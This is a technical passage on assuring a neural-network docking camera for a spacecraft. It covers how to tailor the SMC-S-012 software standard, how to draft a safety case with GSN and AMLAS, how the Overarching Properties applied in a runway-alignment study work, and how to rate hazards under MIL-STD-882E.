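No team can show that such functions have no impact. A workable reading is that the team records where the weights came from, tests the conditions most likely to cause trouble, and uses other means to limit the harm from a wrong estimate. Before taking on that work, the team should train a second network from random weights on the same docking images and compare the two. If the pretrained network is only slightly better, the simplest solution is not to use it.

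Under clause 5.7, a developer need not test reused software against its design if neither the source code nor the design is available. This exemption does not cover the docking network, because the network's architecture is a design and the team must know it to run the network. A team might still argue that the exemption applies because nobody can read the design of a set of weights. The same clause requires unit tests for reused software that helps to satisfy a critical requirement if its source code or design is available, so the docking network needs unit tests.

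### Critical requirements and the room for a safety case

Clause 4.2.5 is the closest SMC-S-012 comes to requiring a safety case. The developer must identify the hardware and software whose failure could violate a critical requirement, and safety is the first type of critical requirement listed. The developer must then devise a strategy to minimise or eliminate the potential for violations, record it in the Software Development Plan, carry it out, and produce evidence of having done so successfully.

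A developer can write the strategy as a safety case, but the clause doesn't require one. The template for the plan has a heading for safety, 4.2.5.1, with no required text of its own beneath it.

Under SMC-S-012, the evidence has to show that the developer carried out its strategy, whereas a safety case has to show that the system is acceptably safe. Suppose the strategy for the docking camera is to run 500 simulated dockings, and the team runs all 500 without a collision. The team has complied, although 500 dockings are far too few to support a limit of 1 collision in 10,000 dockings. Writing a safety case would have exposed the shortfall, because the team would have had to justify running only 500.

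The clause sets no threshold for acceptable risk either. The Space and Missile Systems Center defines safety as the absence of conditions that can cause a hazardous state, and a component with a known error rate cannot meet that definition. The definition treats damage to property as harm, so a collision between two uncrewed spacecraft counts. The definition of reliability fits better, because it is a probability of completing the mission without failure. No one is required to look for reasons the strategy might be wrong. Reviewers use their own knowledge and experience to judge whether the plan "presents a sound approach", and the standard does not require proof that the plan meets such criteria.

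A customer who wants a safety case should therefore ask for one through tailoring, because otherwise a developer can comply with a few paragraphs. The team will also need a hazard analysis from outside SMC-S-012. The Center's instruction requires MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's system safety standard, and a project would normally settle a figure such as 1 in 10,000 during that analysis.

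Clause 4.2.7, on recorded rationale, applies as written and is probably more valuable for a network than for code. The developer must record the reasons for its key decisions, the alternatives it weighed and the criteria it used, in a form that reaches the software's maintainers. The plan defines which decisions are key. If the record is lost, a good maintainer can often reconstruct the reasoning from ordinary code, but can't tell from a file of weights why the team discarded 3,000 overexposed images.

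### Testing

Clause 5.7 requires at least one unit test for each equivalence class, which the standard defines as a set of inputs that all cause the same execution path. All images take the same path through the docking network, so they form one class. A single image therefore meets this requirement and also covers all statements and branches, as the clause requires. Testers must also try values at and around the limits of the acceptable range. For pixels, this produces entirely black or entirely white images, although the difficult cases are more likely to involve glare and shadow.

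The same clause contains a better basis for testing. The tester must draw a representative set of inputs from each class, one that reflects the distribution of values or conditions. The standard's definition makes the size of the set depend on the confidence the project needs. If the class is every image the camera might take under its operating conditions, a representative set is a large random sample of those images. The standard provides no method for calculating the sample size, but a team can use the definition to justify statistical testing to a customer who has never seen it in a software contract. There is also a precedent for ignoring execution paths, since the developer bases the classes for automatically generated code on the design and not on the code.

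Qualification testing, in clause 5.9, is the formal test of whether software meets its requirements. The developer must run the test on an exact duplicate of the flight computer, with the same processor models, instruction set and timing, and preferably with processors from the same batch. This suits a network well, because engineers often round the weights to fit a small processor, which can shift the distance estimates. The testers must not have designed or built the software. Quality assurance staff must also check that the checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, matches the one on record. This check works as well for weights as for programs.

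Each docking lasts 10 minutes, so one duplicate computer running at flight speed would need 69 days to get through 10,000 simulated dockings. The team could buy more duplicates, or ask to run most of the images on faster machines after showing that their outputs match the duplicate's.

The team also cannot rehearse thousands of dockings in orbit. Clause 5.9 requires real interfaces where possible and validated high-fidelity simulations elsewhere. Clause 5.2.2 requires the developer to validate each part of the test environment before using it to verify a requirement. The team must therefore show that its rendered images are good enough before it can count any test that relies on them. This requirement is useful because real sunlight can differ greatly from rendered light, but the standard does not specify how closely the images must match real ones.

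Two other requirements in clause 5.9 can do harm if a team applies them literally. Before the formal test, the developer must complete a successful dry run of every test case on the same version of the software. If a case fails, the developer must revise and retest until all actual results match the expected results. These requirements are sensible for ordinary code, where a failed test usually reveals a fixable fault. But if each test case is one image, a network with a permitted error rate may never pass them all. A team that keeps retraining the network until it passes on a fixed set of images has in effect trained it on the test set.

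Using new images for each attempt helps, but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an inadequate network has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the team retrains it ten times without improving it, and tests each version on new images, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Anyone who reads the final result therefore needs to know how many attempts came before it. The developer must already keep a log of all qualification testing, including dry runs.

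### Configuration management, reviews and corrections

Clause 5.14 needs no change. It requires the developer to control every product it develops or uses under the contract, label each version, and keep past versions retrievable. The baseline for each build must include the source code and "other files necessary for generating the executable code and data files". For a network, those other files are the images, the labels, the training scripts and settings, and the record of which images the team used for training and which for testing. The team still has to choose between controlling single images and controlling batches. Somebody must review the impact of every change before it enters the library, and reviewing 200,000 images one at a time would be impractical.

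Clause 5.2.1 requires the developer to keep its tools current. This is a problem because a new version of the training software can produce a different network from the same images. The team should therefore agree to freeze its tools between the final training run and the end of qualification.

Under clause 5.15, colleagues must review all the main work products, including data files, and one criterion is that the intended audience can understand them. A network's weights cannot meet this criterion, because reading them does not reveal how the network judges distance. Ten million weights, printed at 500 to a page, would also fill 20,000 pages. Reviewers would make better use of their time by checking the data requirements, a random sample of the labels, the training scripts and the test results.

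Clause 5.16, on quality assurance, applies as written. Quality assurance staff check whether the work follows the contract and the plan, and they must have enough independence and authority to insist on corrections. For a network, one of their most useful checks is that no test image also appears in the training set. Comparing checksums will find exact copies but miss near-duplicates, such as two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart. The plan should therefore assign all the images from each approach to the same set, either training or testing.

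Clause 5.17 requires a report on every discrepancy, meaning any departure from what people would expect based on the requirements. One bad distance estimate may not count if the requirement allows a certain rate of them. If each one did, a million test images with a 1% error rate could leave the team with 10,000 reports to write. Ignoring individual errors would be worse, because 200 of them might share the same Sun angle. The team could sensibly group errors by condition and treat each group as one discrepancy.

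The report form fits a network better than one might expect, because its example failure modes include "Provide wrong answer and continue" and its causes include incorrect or missing data. But when the data are right and nobody made a mistake, the only remaining cause may be "Other". The developer must also confirm that each correction has introduced no new problems. After retraining, this means repeating all the tests, because the new network may misjudge images that the old one judged correctly.

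### What the standard lacks

SMC-S-012 has stronger requirements for controlling data than for data quality. A developer could store, label and archive a set of images as required even if every image showed the satellite in full sunlight, because no clause requires training data to represent the operating conditions. The standard also doesn't require test data to be independent of training data.

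SMC-S-012 has no specific requirement for labels either. The closest is that the developer must record the calibration dates of test equipment. Those records might expose the 10 cm labelling error from the earlier example, but only if the team counted the measuring instrument as test equipment. A second, independent instrument would be a better safeguard.

No single clause covers retraining. Any change to the software rightly triggers regression tests, but running the same regression images after every retraining slowly turns them into training data. When maintenance passes to another organisation, the developer must also show that the software "can be regenerated" there, which the standard explains as compiling, linking and loading. Retraining on the same images may produce different weights because of random starting values and small differences in the arithmetic. The developer and customer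 need to decide whether an equally good network is enough. Either way, the customer will need the images and the training software. Clause 5.2.5 helps because it requires that the customer already have, or be able to obtain, any tools needed for maintenance that the developer does not deliver.

SMC-S-012 contains little on statistical performance beyond its definitions of reliability and of a representative set. After qualification testing, the developer records whether each requirement passed or failed, but does not have to state how many trials the result is based on or how much confidence it warrants.

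### A tailoring table for the docking camera

The customer can fill these gaps by adding requirements. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Specialty and Systems Engineering Supplement to IEEE-15288.1* (2017) is a precedent for publishing such changes to a systems engineering standard as a separate document. The wording below is the author's proposal for the docking camera, not official guidance. The last column shows whether each change belongs in the contract, because it alters or adds a "shall", or can go in the Software Development Plan.

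| Clause | Proposed wording | Place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2.3 Traceability | For the network, the developer shall trace each requirement to the data requirements derived from it, the image sets that meet them, the training run and the weights file, and back. The developer shall not offer these links as evidence that the network has no unintended behaviour. | Contract |
| 4.2.4 Reused software | Weights trained outside the contract are reusable software. The developer shall record their source, checksum, licence and known training data, and shall compare the finished network with one trained from random weights on the same docking images. The safety case shall address any remaining undesired functions. | Contract |
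| 4.2.5 Critical requirements | The developer shall present its safety strategy as a safety case. The main claim shall be that wrong distance estimates cause fewer than 1 collision in 10,000 dockings under the stated operating conditions. A person outside the development team shall record reasons to doubt the claim, and the developer shall answer each one. | Contract |
| 4.2.7 Rationale | Key decisions include the choice of image sources, the labelling method, the exclusion of any images, the architecture, the measure of error, and the selection of one trained network over others. | Plan |
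| 5.7.2 Unit testing | For the network, the developer shall define test classes by distance, Sun angle, background and the satellite's orientation, and not by execution path. The test plan shall state the number of images in each class and the confidence that this number supports. | Contract |
| 5.9.2 Flight computer | The developer may run part of the qualification test on other computers after showing, on a sample that the acquirer accepts, that their outputs match those of the duplicate flight computer within a stated tolerance. | Contract |
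| 5.9.3 Test labels (new) | The developer shall measure distances for real test images with a different instrument from the one used for training images, and shall record the calibration of both. | Contract |
| 5.9.4, 5.9.5 Dry runs and retests | Each test case for the network is a set of dockings with a maximum number of failures, fixed before testing. Dry runs shall use other images. After any change to the network, the developer shall use new qualification images and report the total number of attempts. | Contract |
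| 5.13.9 Maintenance | To regenerate the network is to retrain it from the controlled images and scripts and meet the same acceptance criteria. The new weights need not match the old ones. | Contract |
| 5.15 Reviews | Reviewers shall examine the data requirements, a random sample of labels, the training scripts and the test results in place of the weights file. | Contract |
| 5.17 Corrective action | The developer shall treat wrong estimates that share an operating condition as instances of one discrepancy. Any error that would have caused a collision shall have its own report at the highest severity, even if the overall error rate is acceptable. | Plan |

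The customer is most likely to resist the change to clauses 5.9.4 and 5.9.5, because it lets a component pass a formal test despite failing some trials, and military customers may be reluctant to sign that. But if the contract requires a correct answer on every image, the easiest ways to comply are to choose easy images or train on the test set. The customer would then receive a perfect score that doesn't show how the network will perform at the next docking.

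## Setting out the safety argument before the evidence exists

Under the proposed change to clause 4.2.5, the docking camera's developer has to present its safety strategy as a safety case. It should draft the argument before it collects any images, because a team can gather some of the evidence only at the right moment. If the draft includes the claim that the distance labels are accurate, somebody will ask what could support it, and the team can add a second measuring instrument to the test rig. If nobody writes the claim down until a year later, the team will already have collected the images without that instrument. Likewise, if the argument relies on the developers not having seen the test images, the team has to withhold those images from the start.

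A team could start from a list of evidence instead. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, compiled such a list at NASA for the FAA and the aviation industry. It covers networks that learn from labelled data and stay fixed in use, and has six groups:

- **Operating context:** a description of the operating conditions, parameter by parameter, with the permitted range of each and links to the system's requirements.
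- **Requirements:** reviews, simulations or proofs showing that the requirements are valid and complete, and that some possible system could meet all of them at once.
- **Data:** checks that the labels are accurate and that the data cover the full range of every parameter.
- **Performance:** reasons why the chosen measure of error suits the task and relates to safety, with results for the network during training, after training and in its installed form.
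- **Architecture:** filters that reject unsuitable inputs, and monitors that can switch to a fallback.
- **Verification:** tests and mathematical analysis of the network, both alone and inside the larger system.

All of this would be useful for the docking camera. But the list does not specify how much evidence is enough at each level of criticality, and Agogino and colleagues acknowledge that they left the reasoning connecting evidence to assurance implicit. Holloway and Graydon found a similar gap in DO-178C. A team could produce some evidence under all six headings and still not know whether collisions will be rarer than 1 in 10,000 dockings.

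A list also doesn't show how to resolve conflicts between its items. Agogino and colleagues want data that represent real conditions, and for some tasks they also want data balanced between common and rare cases. They note that a balanced dataset is biased if some cases are rare in reality. Suppose that 2% of dockings happen against a bright Earth. Whether the dataset should show a bright Earth in 2% or 20% of its images depends on the claim the data must support. A larger share would help the network learn to cope with a bright Earth, but an estimate of the overall failure rate needs the true 2%, or a correction for the difference.

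### Writing the argument down

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard way to draw a safety argument as a diagram. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a short introduction to it. A claim, called a goal, sits at the top. A strategy explains how the claims below it support it. Context states the conditions in which a claim holds. An assumption is a statement accepted as true without support, and a justification gives the reason for a choice. Each branch ends in evidence, called a solution. A small diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

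The same structure works as indented text. A first draft for the docking camera might look like this:

- **Claim 1.** Wrong distance estimates cause fewer than 1 collision in 10,000 dockings.
  - *Context:* The spacecraft approaches one type of satellite from 20 m to 2 m over 10 minutes, within stated ranges of Sun angle, background and orientation.
  - *Context:* The guidance software steers by the network's estimates, and an independent sensor can stop the approach.
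  - *Assumption:* The hazard analysis has found every way in which a wrong distance can lead to a collision.
  - *Strategy:* Argue separately about how often the network is dangerously wrong, what happens when it is, and whether conditions in orbit match those assumed.
  - **Claim 2.** A network that meets its requirements is dangerously wrong no more often than its share of the risk allows.
    - *Evidence:* Simulated dockings with deliberate errors in the distances.
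  - **Claim 3.** The installed network meets its requirements under the stated conditions.
    - **Claim 3.1.** The images represent those conditions, and their labels are accurate.
      - *Evidence:* Counts of images by condition; a comparison of two measuring instruments.
    - **Claim 3.2.** The network meets its requirements on images that its developers have never seen.
      - *Evidence:* Test results; records of who had access to the test images.
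    - **Claim 3.3.** The flight computer produces the same estimates as the machine used for testing, within a stated tolerance.
      - *Evidence:* A comparison of outputs on the same images.
  - **Claim 4.** When the network is dangerously wrong, the independent sensor stops the approach in time. *(Needs support.)*
  - **Claim 5.** The spacecraft detects conditions outside the stated ranges and backs away. *(Needs support.)*

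Even this short draft changes what the team does. Claim 3.2 depends on access records for the folder of test images, which few developers would think to keep. Claim 4 is about the times when the network is wrong, so a test showing that the sensor works 99% of the time overall would not support it. If glare affects both the camera and the sensor, the sensor may do much worse when the network is wrong than it does overall.

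GSN does not check the reasoning, so a team can draw a complete diagram, with evidence at the end of every branch, for a bad argument. Argument patterns, which are reusable diagrams with blanks for the details of a particular system, carry a similar risk. They save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

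The best-known set of patterns for machine learning is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. It was first published in Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and the 2025 paper by Paterson and colleagues is the journal version. A team works through the six stages of AMLAS while it develops the network, and goes back to an earlier stage whenever it finds a problem there during a later one. At the end of each stage, the team fills in that stage's pattern, and the completed patterns together form the component's safety case.

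| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs | Top claim of the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component satisfies these requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements; in 2025 also the system and environment descriptions | Machine-learning safety requirements; results of validating them | The developed model satisfies the component's safety requirements |
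| 3. Data | Machine-learning safety requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets; a log of how the team made them; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | Machine-learning safety requirements; development data; internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
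| 5. Verification | Machine-learning safety requirements; verification data; the model | Verification results; a log or justification of the verification data | The model satisfies each machine-learning safety requirement |
| 6. Deployment (2025) | The model; descriptions of the system, its environment and the target computer | An assumptions log; a report on the target computer; an integration test plan and results | The deployed component satisfies its safety requirements |

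Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a machine-learning component that finds stop signs in a self-driving car's camera images. In the scoping stage, they start from how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many video frames will show each sign, and how much distance the car needs to stop. This leads to three requirements. The component must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 m of it, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position. None of these requirements is specific to machine learning. The pattern divides the argument between development and deployment. It also explicitly assumes that the system's safety process has identified the right requirements, and the safety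 case for the whole vehicle has to support that assumption.

In the second stage, the team turns these requirements into measurable properties of the model, including at least performance and robustness. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score falls when the network misses signs, reports false ones or puts them in the wrong place. The network must meet this threshold across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage.

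The pattern for this stage has one claim that the model meets the translated requirements and another that the translation is valid. The second claim is necessary because, in the example, a network that found 91% of the signs, placed them well and raised no false alarms would score about 0.91 and pass, although the original requirement was 95%. Paterson and colleagues, however, tell the team to justify the threshold against all three original requirements, and an honest attempt would reveal the discrepancy. Hawkins and colleagues had already warned against relying too heavily on a single measure. The docking team would make a similar mistake if it replaced a limit on dangerous overestimates of distance with a limit on mean squared error.

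The data stage produces three datasets. Developers train and tune the network on development data, and compare candidate networks on internal test data. A separate team collects the verification data, looking for realistic ways to make the network fail, and keeps these images from the developers. Data requirements must address four properties:

- **Relevance:** the data match the intended use. Paterson and colleagues imagine images from German roads, from which a team building for British roads must remove the signs that don't apply.
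- **Completeness:** the data cover the relevant combinations of conditions. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations for 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction.
- **Accuracy:** the measurements and labels are right. Hawkins and colleagues cite work by Krause and colleagues in which the same three eye specialists labelled retinal images in two ways. A model made 30% fewer errors when the labels came from discussion between the specialists than when they came from a majority vote.
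- **Balance:** each class, and each important condition, has enough examples.

The pattern separates the claim that the data requirements are good enough from the claim that the data meet them. Hawkins and colleagues accept that no dataset can guarantee a safe model, so the first claim is only that the requirements make it possible to train one.

The argument for the learning stage is probably the weakest of the six. One branch uses the internal test results. The other rests on the claim that the model type, parameters and development process are all appropriate, and the evidence for all three is the same development log. A log can show that someone considered a decision and gave a reason, but not that the decision was right.

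Verification must be independent of development, and the team can use testing, mathematical proof or both. Testing needs a supporting claim that the test platform is sufficiently like the operational one, and proof needs a supporting claim that the mathematical property expresses the intent of the requirement. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that a network's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06, which reveals little about how the network will behave in rain.

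None of the three AMLAS datasets seems intended to be both typical and hidden from the developers. Supporting Claim 1 requires a dataset that is both, because the claim is about a rate. The verification images deliberately over-represent difficult cases, so the failure rate on them is not the failure rate in orbit. The internal test images may be more typical, but developers use them to choose between networks. The docking team should therefore set aside a fourth dataset, drawn at random from the conditions it expects.

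The 2025 journal version mainly changes the deployment stage. Under the 2021 version, a team predicted the wrong inputs and outputs that might occur, recorded them in an "erroneous behaviour log", and tested the whole system in realistic scenarios. Under the 2025 version, the team instead records its assumptions about the hardware, software and operating conditions, checks that the target computer matches them, and writes a test plan explaining why the tests are sufficient. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely, so the team repeats its verification on that computer.

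The journal version also covers what happens after deployment in more detail. Online monitoring checks the network's performance during use, while offline monitoring looks for wider changes that could make the safety requirements out of date. Paterson and colleagues cite a decision-support system for prostate cancer whose deployment revealed hazardous conditions the designers had not identified. In one, the system correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue.

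The 2025 pattern also loses a useful part of the 2021 version, its separate claims that the system would detect the network's erroneous behaviour and respond acceptably. The corresponding claim is now that people will manage violations of the deployment assumptions. But a network can misjudge the distance in an ordinary image even when every assumption holds. The docking team should use the newer stage and keep the older log, because Claim 4 depends on knowing which errors the independent sensor has to catch.

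AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, and mainly networks trained on labelled data before use. Paterson and colleagues list several open questions, including how to define precise safety measures and how to justify the data properties on safety grounds. Craft Prospect, a small-satellite company, reports on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that it applied the method to a simulated wildfire-monitoring mission and then to other space technology.

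### The Overarching Properties

AMLAS follows the order in which people build a network. The FAA and NASA are considering a different approach, which starts from three properties that the finished product should have. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, describe it in a study that GE Aerospace carried out for the FAA. The two agencies see these Overarching Properties as a possible basis for accepting software that existing standards do not fit. The definitions come from a 2019 report by Holloway, who also helped to reconstruct DO-178C's argument:

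- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is a correct and complete account of the behaviour that people want.
- **Correctness:** the implementation is correct with respect to that defined behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

The docking camera would lack Intent if its requirement for 5% accuracy were too loose to prevent collisions, and it would lack Correctness if its estimates were wrong by 8%. Suppose a programmer left a test mode in the inference code that fixes the distance estimate at 10 m. The camera would lack Innocuity if anything could switch that mode on during an approach, even if every required function worked.

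Innocuity is the hardest of the three to show for a network, because a reviewer cannot divide the weights into parts that match requirements, and nobody can test every input. Reviewers can check Intent and Correctness against a written statement, but Innocuity concerns whatever that statement leaves out.

### GE Aerospace's runway study

Paul and colleagues had previously applied the properties to a function at DAL D. For a harder case, they devised a system that keeps an aircraft's nose pointing along the centre of the runway after touchdown. They assumed it was DAL A, which is beyond the limit of the draft ARP6983. They considered one version with a person who can override the autopilot (EASA Level 2) and one without (Level 3B).

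The system has three cameras, on the nose and both wings. Each sends images to its own perception unit, which contains a filter for unsuitable images and a trained network. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. A flight management system compares the three sets of estimates and commands the autopilot.

The data and networks came from earlier research and are public. The images show a simulated Cessna on one simulated runway, as seen by a camera on the right wing. Before an image reaches the network, software removes the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the image to grey, and reduces it to a grid of 8 by 16 values. The network is tiny, with layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons and two outputs. The researchers trained one network for each of four conditions and a fifth on all four together, using 179,327 training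 images and 26,396 test images in total. Lower errors are better:

| Training images | Tested in afternoon | Tested in morning | Tested in overcast | Tested at night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Afternoon | 3.27 | 3.91 | 3.27 | 68.90 |
| Morning | 4.74 | 2.32 | 2.94 | 103.40 |
| Overcast | 3.88 | 2.62 | 1.17 | 78.47 |
| Night | 71.08 | 69.61 | 58.09 | 21.59 |
| All four | 3.73 | 3.23 | 2.73 | 15.74 |

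The network trained only on morning data shows distribution shift: its error is about 45 times as large at night as in the morning. Paul and colleagues use the network trained on all four conditions. It does better at night than the network trained only on night data, but its error at night is still at least four times its error in any daytime condition.

The figures do not show whether the network is accurate enough to land an aircraft. Each one combines squared errors in position and angle, so nobody can convert it into metres from the centreline. It also can't be checked against the sample requirements, which include computing the angle but set no tolerance and omit the distance from the centreline. All the images come from the right wing, so they provide no evidence about the other two cameras.

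The safety assessment is more developed. Paul and colleagues identify six failure conditions at three levels and rate them all as catastrophic:

- **Whole system:** the aircraft loses lateral steering, or steers incorrectly.
- **Perception units together:** all three stop supplying data, or their combined data are dangerously misleading.
- **Network:** a common disturbance that was missing from the training data, such as noise or tilt, causes a wrong estimate. Alternatively, the inputs change, perhaps after a camera recalibration, and the filter rejects them, leaving no estimate at all.

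This list is meant to be representative, not exhaustive. Each property has its own argument, built from premises that a developer would have to support with evidence.

The Intent argument covers the requirements, which must be correct, complete and verifiable, and the development data, which must suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious examples. The Correctness argument covers the training process, the data for the final tests, and the checks on the network both after training and on its target computer. The developers and the final testers must use separate data.

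For Innocuity, Paul and colleagues replace the search for unneeded parts with a search for harmful behaviour. Their failure conditions include any behaviour that can lead to a higher-level failure, even the occasional wrong answer that engineers expect from a good network. The developer identifies every failure condition of the component and writes a requirement to mitigate each one, either in the component or in the system that receives its output. If this succeeds, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact.

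The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the assessment has found every failure condition, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote is hard to prove for such a system. In practice, a developer can show only that the failures it knows about have mitigations. This is worth showing, but it is weaker than Innocuity as Holloway defined it.

The main mitigation in the study also has problems. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three sets of estimates disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. If the three networks learned from similar images, they might make similar mistakes at night and agree on a wrong answer. If they do disagree, the announcement turns misleading data into lost data, which the same assessment also rates as catastrophic. A pilot could take over, but the Level 3B version has no pilot. Paul and colleagues present the three cameras only as a simple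 illustration, and a real design would need another way to steer. A failure of the docking camera is easier to handle because its spacecraft can stop and back away.

The study assumes DAL A to test the arguments. It does not supply evidence for their premises, so it does not show that a network can reach that level. Paul and colleagues leave open how to define an unsuitable image precisely enough to build the filter, how to calculate a network's failure probability as engineers do for an ordinary sensor, how to test whether data are representative, and how to detect a network's failures in operation. These questions are among the hardest in the field, and a developer would need to answer most of them before a DAL A argument could persuade a regulator.

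### Choosing a method

AMLAS gives a team much more direction than the Overarching Properties do. The 2025 version has 18 activities, and it specifies which documents each should produce and where they fit in the argument. The team must still decide what error rate is acceptable, how much data is enough, and whether its tests are hard enough. With the Overarching Properties, it must decide nearly everything else as well, because Paul and colleagues deliberately prescribe no tools or procedures. They expect each project to write its own plan, with rigour to match its DAL. Under either method, the docking team would have to decide for itself whether to simulate 500 dockings or 50,000.

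The Overarching Properties draw more attention to unwanted behaviour than AMLAS does, because innocuity is one of the three properties the argument must establish. In AMLAS, the team analyses the model's outputs for new kinds of failure and writes requirements to prevent hazardous ones, but no top-level claim depends on having done this well.

AMLAS is the better choice for a team that is starting a new network and can collect evidence as it goes, particularly one that has not written a safety case before. The Overarching Properties make more sense when the FAA is the regulator and has agreed to consider them. They may also suit a component that already exists. Paul and colleagues cite work by Graydon and Cronin, who showed retrospectively that software that keeps aircraft within set boundaries had all three properties. That was ordinary software, though, and a developer who inherits a neural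 network without records of its training data would struggle to support the Intent argument.

The docking team should use AMLAS, because its network doesn't exist yet and its customer has not agreed to the Overarching Properties. It should also borrow Innocuity by adding a sixth claim to the draft, that every identified way in which the network could mislead the guidance software has a mitigation. The evidence should include a record of how the team searched for these failures, so that someone from outside the team can look for any it missed.

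## Deriving requirements and sharing the risk with an independent check

The draft argument for the docking camera has no numbers yet below its top claim. Claim 2 depends on the network's share of the risk, which nobody has set. Claims 4 and 5, on the independent sensor and on unsuitable conditions, have no support. To fill these gaps, the team starts from the hazard and derives limits for the network that a tester can check, and decides how much of the risk to assign to the independent sensor.

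### Rating the hazard

On a US military project, this work starts with MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The team identifies hazards, rates each by severity and probability, chooses ways to reduce the risk and checks that they work. An authority outside the team then accepts any remaining risk. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might revise it or replace it with a non-government standard. But GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists the amended version of September 2023 as active, and an Air Force supplement of May 2026 still relies on it.

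A mishap counts as catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. A collision between two spacecraft would almost certainly cost that much, even with nobody aboard. The standard has six probability levels, from "frequent" to "eliminated", which apply over the life of an item. A spacecraft that makes 50 dockings, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision, has about a 1 in 200 chance of colliding during its life. The project has to write down which numbers belong to which level. "Remote" (unlikely, but possible) seems the best fit for that chance, and a catastrophic, remote mishap is a "serious" risk, the second highest of four grades. So a team that meets its limit of 1 in 10,000 still has a risk that someone senior must formally accept.

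The standard also ranks the ways of reducing risk. The best is to remove the hazard by choosing a different design, and the second is to change the design so that a mishap is less likely or less severe. Engineered safety features come next, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. A rangefinder that stops the approach is an engineered safety feature, so it is the third choice. Before adding one, the team should ask whether the spacecraft could wait at 5 m and reach across with a robotic arm, or cover the last few metres so slowly that a bump would do no damage.

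Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers rate software by its degree of control instead of its probability of failure, on the grounds that they cannot estimate that probability as they do for hardware. Software is in category 1 if it controls hazardous hardware and nothing else can intervene safely. It is in category 2 if independent safety mechanisms have time to act. The docking network would be in category 1 on its own, but adding the rangefinder would move it to category 2. Severity and control category together determine how rigorous the development must be.

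This is reasonable for the inference code, but it leaves out the network's error rate, which a team can measure on a representative sample of images. Civil aviation also generally avoids assigning probabilities to software, and Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues for an exception. A fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image, but its errors still occur with some frequency because the images that cause them do.

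### Writing down the operating conditions

An error rate is meaningless until the team has stated the operating conditions it applies to. Experts usually write these down. For the docking camera, they would set ranges for the distance, the Sun angle, the background and the satellite's orientation. The relations between parameters are harder to specify than the ranges, and Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that they can be almost impossible to define in advance. For example, whether glare reaches the lens depends on both the Sun angle and the direction the satellite's panels face. A list of separate ranges must either admit combinations that blind the camera or exclude a whole band of Sun angles.

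Experts can also write conditions that nobody can check. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds runways in landing images. Their operating conditions required clear daylight, but the image files didn't record weather or lighting. They could check only the aircraft's position and tilt, and by that test just 64% of the training images met the conditions.

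Christensen and colleagues derive the conditions from recorded data instead. They treat each recorded condition xᵢ as the centre of a small hill, and combine the hills into a score between 0 and 1 for any new condition x:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

The matrix Σᵢ sets the width of each hill according to how close the neighbouring records are. A condition is inside if its score reaches a threshold. To choose the threshold, the team holds back some valid records and decides what share of them it can tolerate excluding. If the team also has records of forbidden conditions, the method narrows the nearest hills until those conditions fall outside.

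Christensen and colleagues tried this on data for ACAS X, a new family of systems that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They used simplified versions of its vertical and horizontal parts, for which they knew the true limits. More than 99% of the conditions the method accepted were valid. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of held-back records, it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded data did not cover large parts of the permitted range.

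The method will also include unsafe conditions if pilots have flown in them and survived, because those flights are in the records. Christensen and colleagues say that the result shows where data are dense, not where it is safe to operate. The docking team also has few recorded dockings with its satellite to draw on, and conditions derived from rendered images would mostly reproduce the ranges that someone typed into the renderer.

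The two descriptions are most useful when compared. If a condition is on the experts' list but absent from the data, the team can collect images of it or remove it from the list. Someone has to decide whether to allow conditions that appear only in the data. The comparison does not measure how thoroughly the tests cover the agreed conditions.

### Which errors are dangerous

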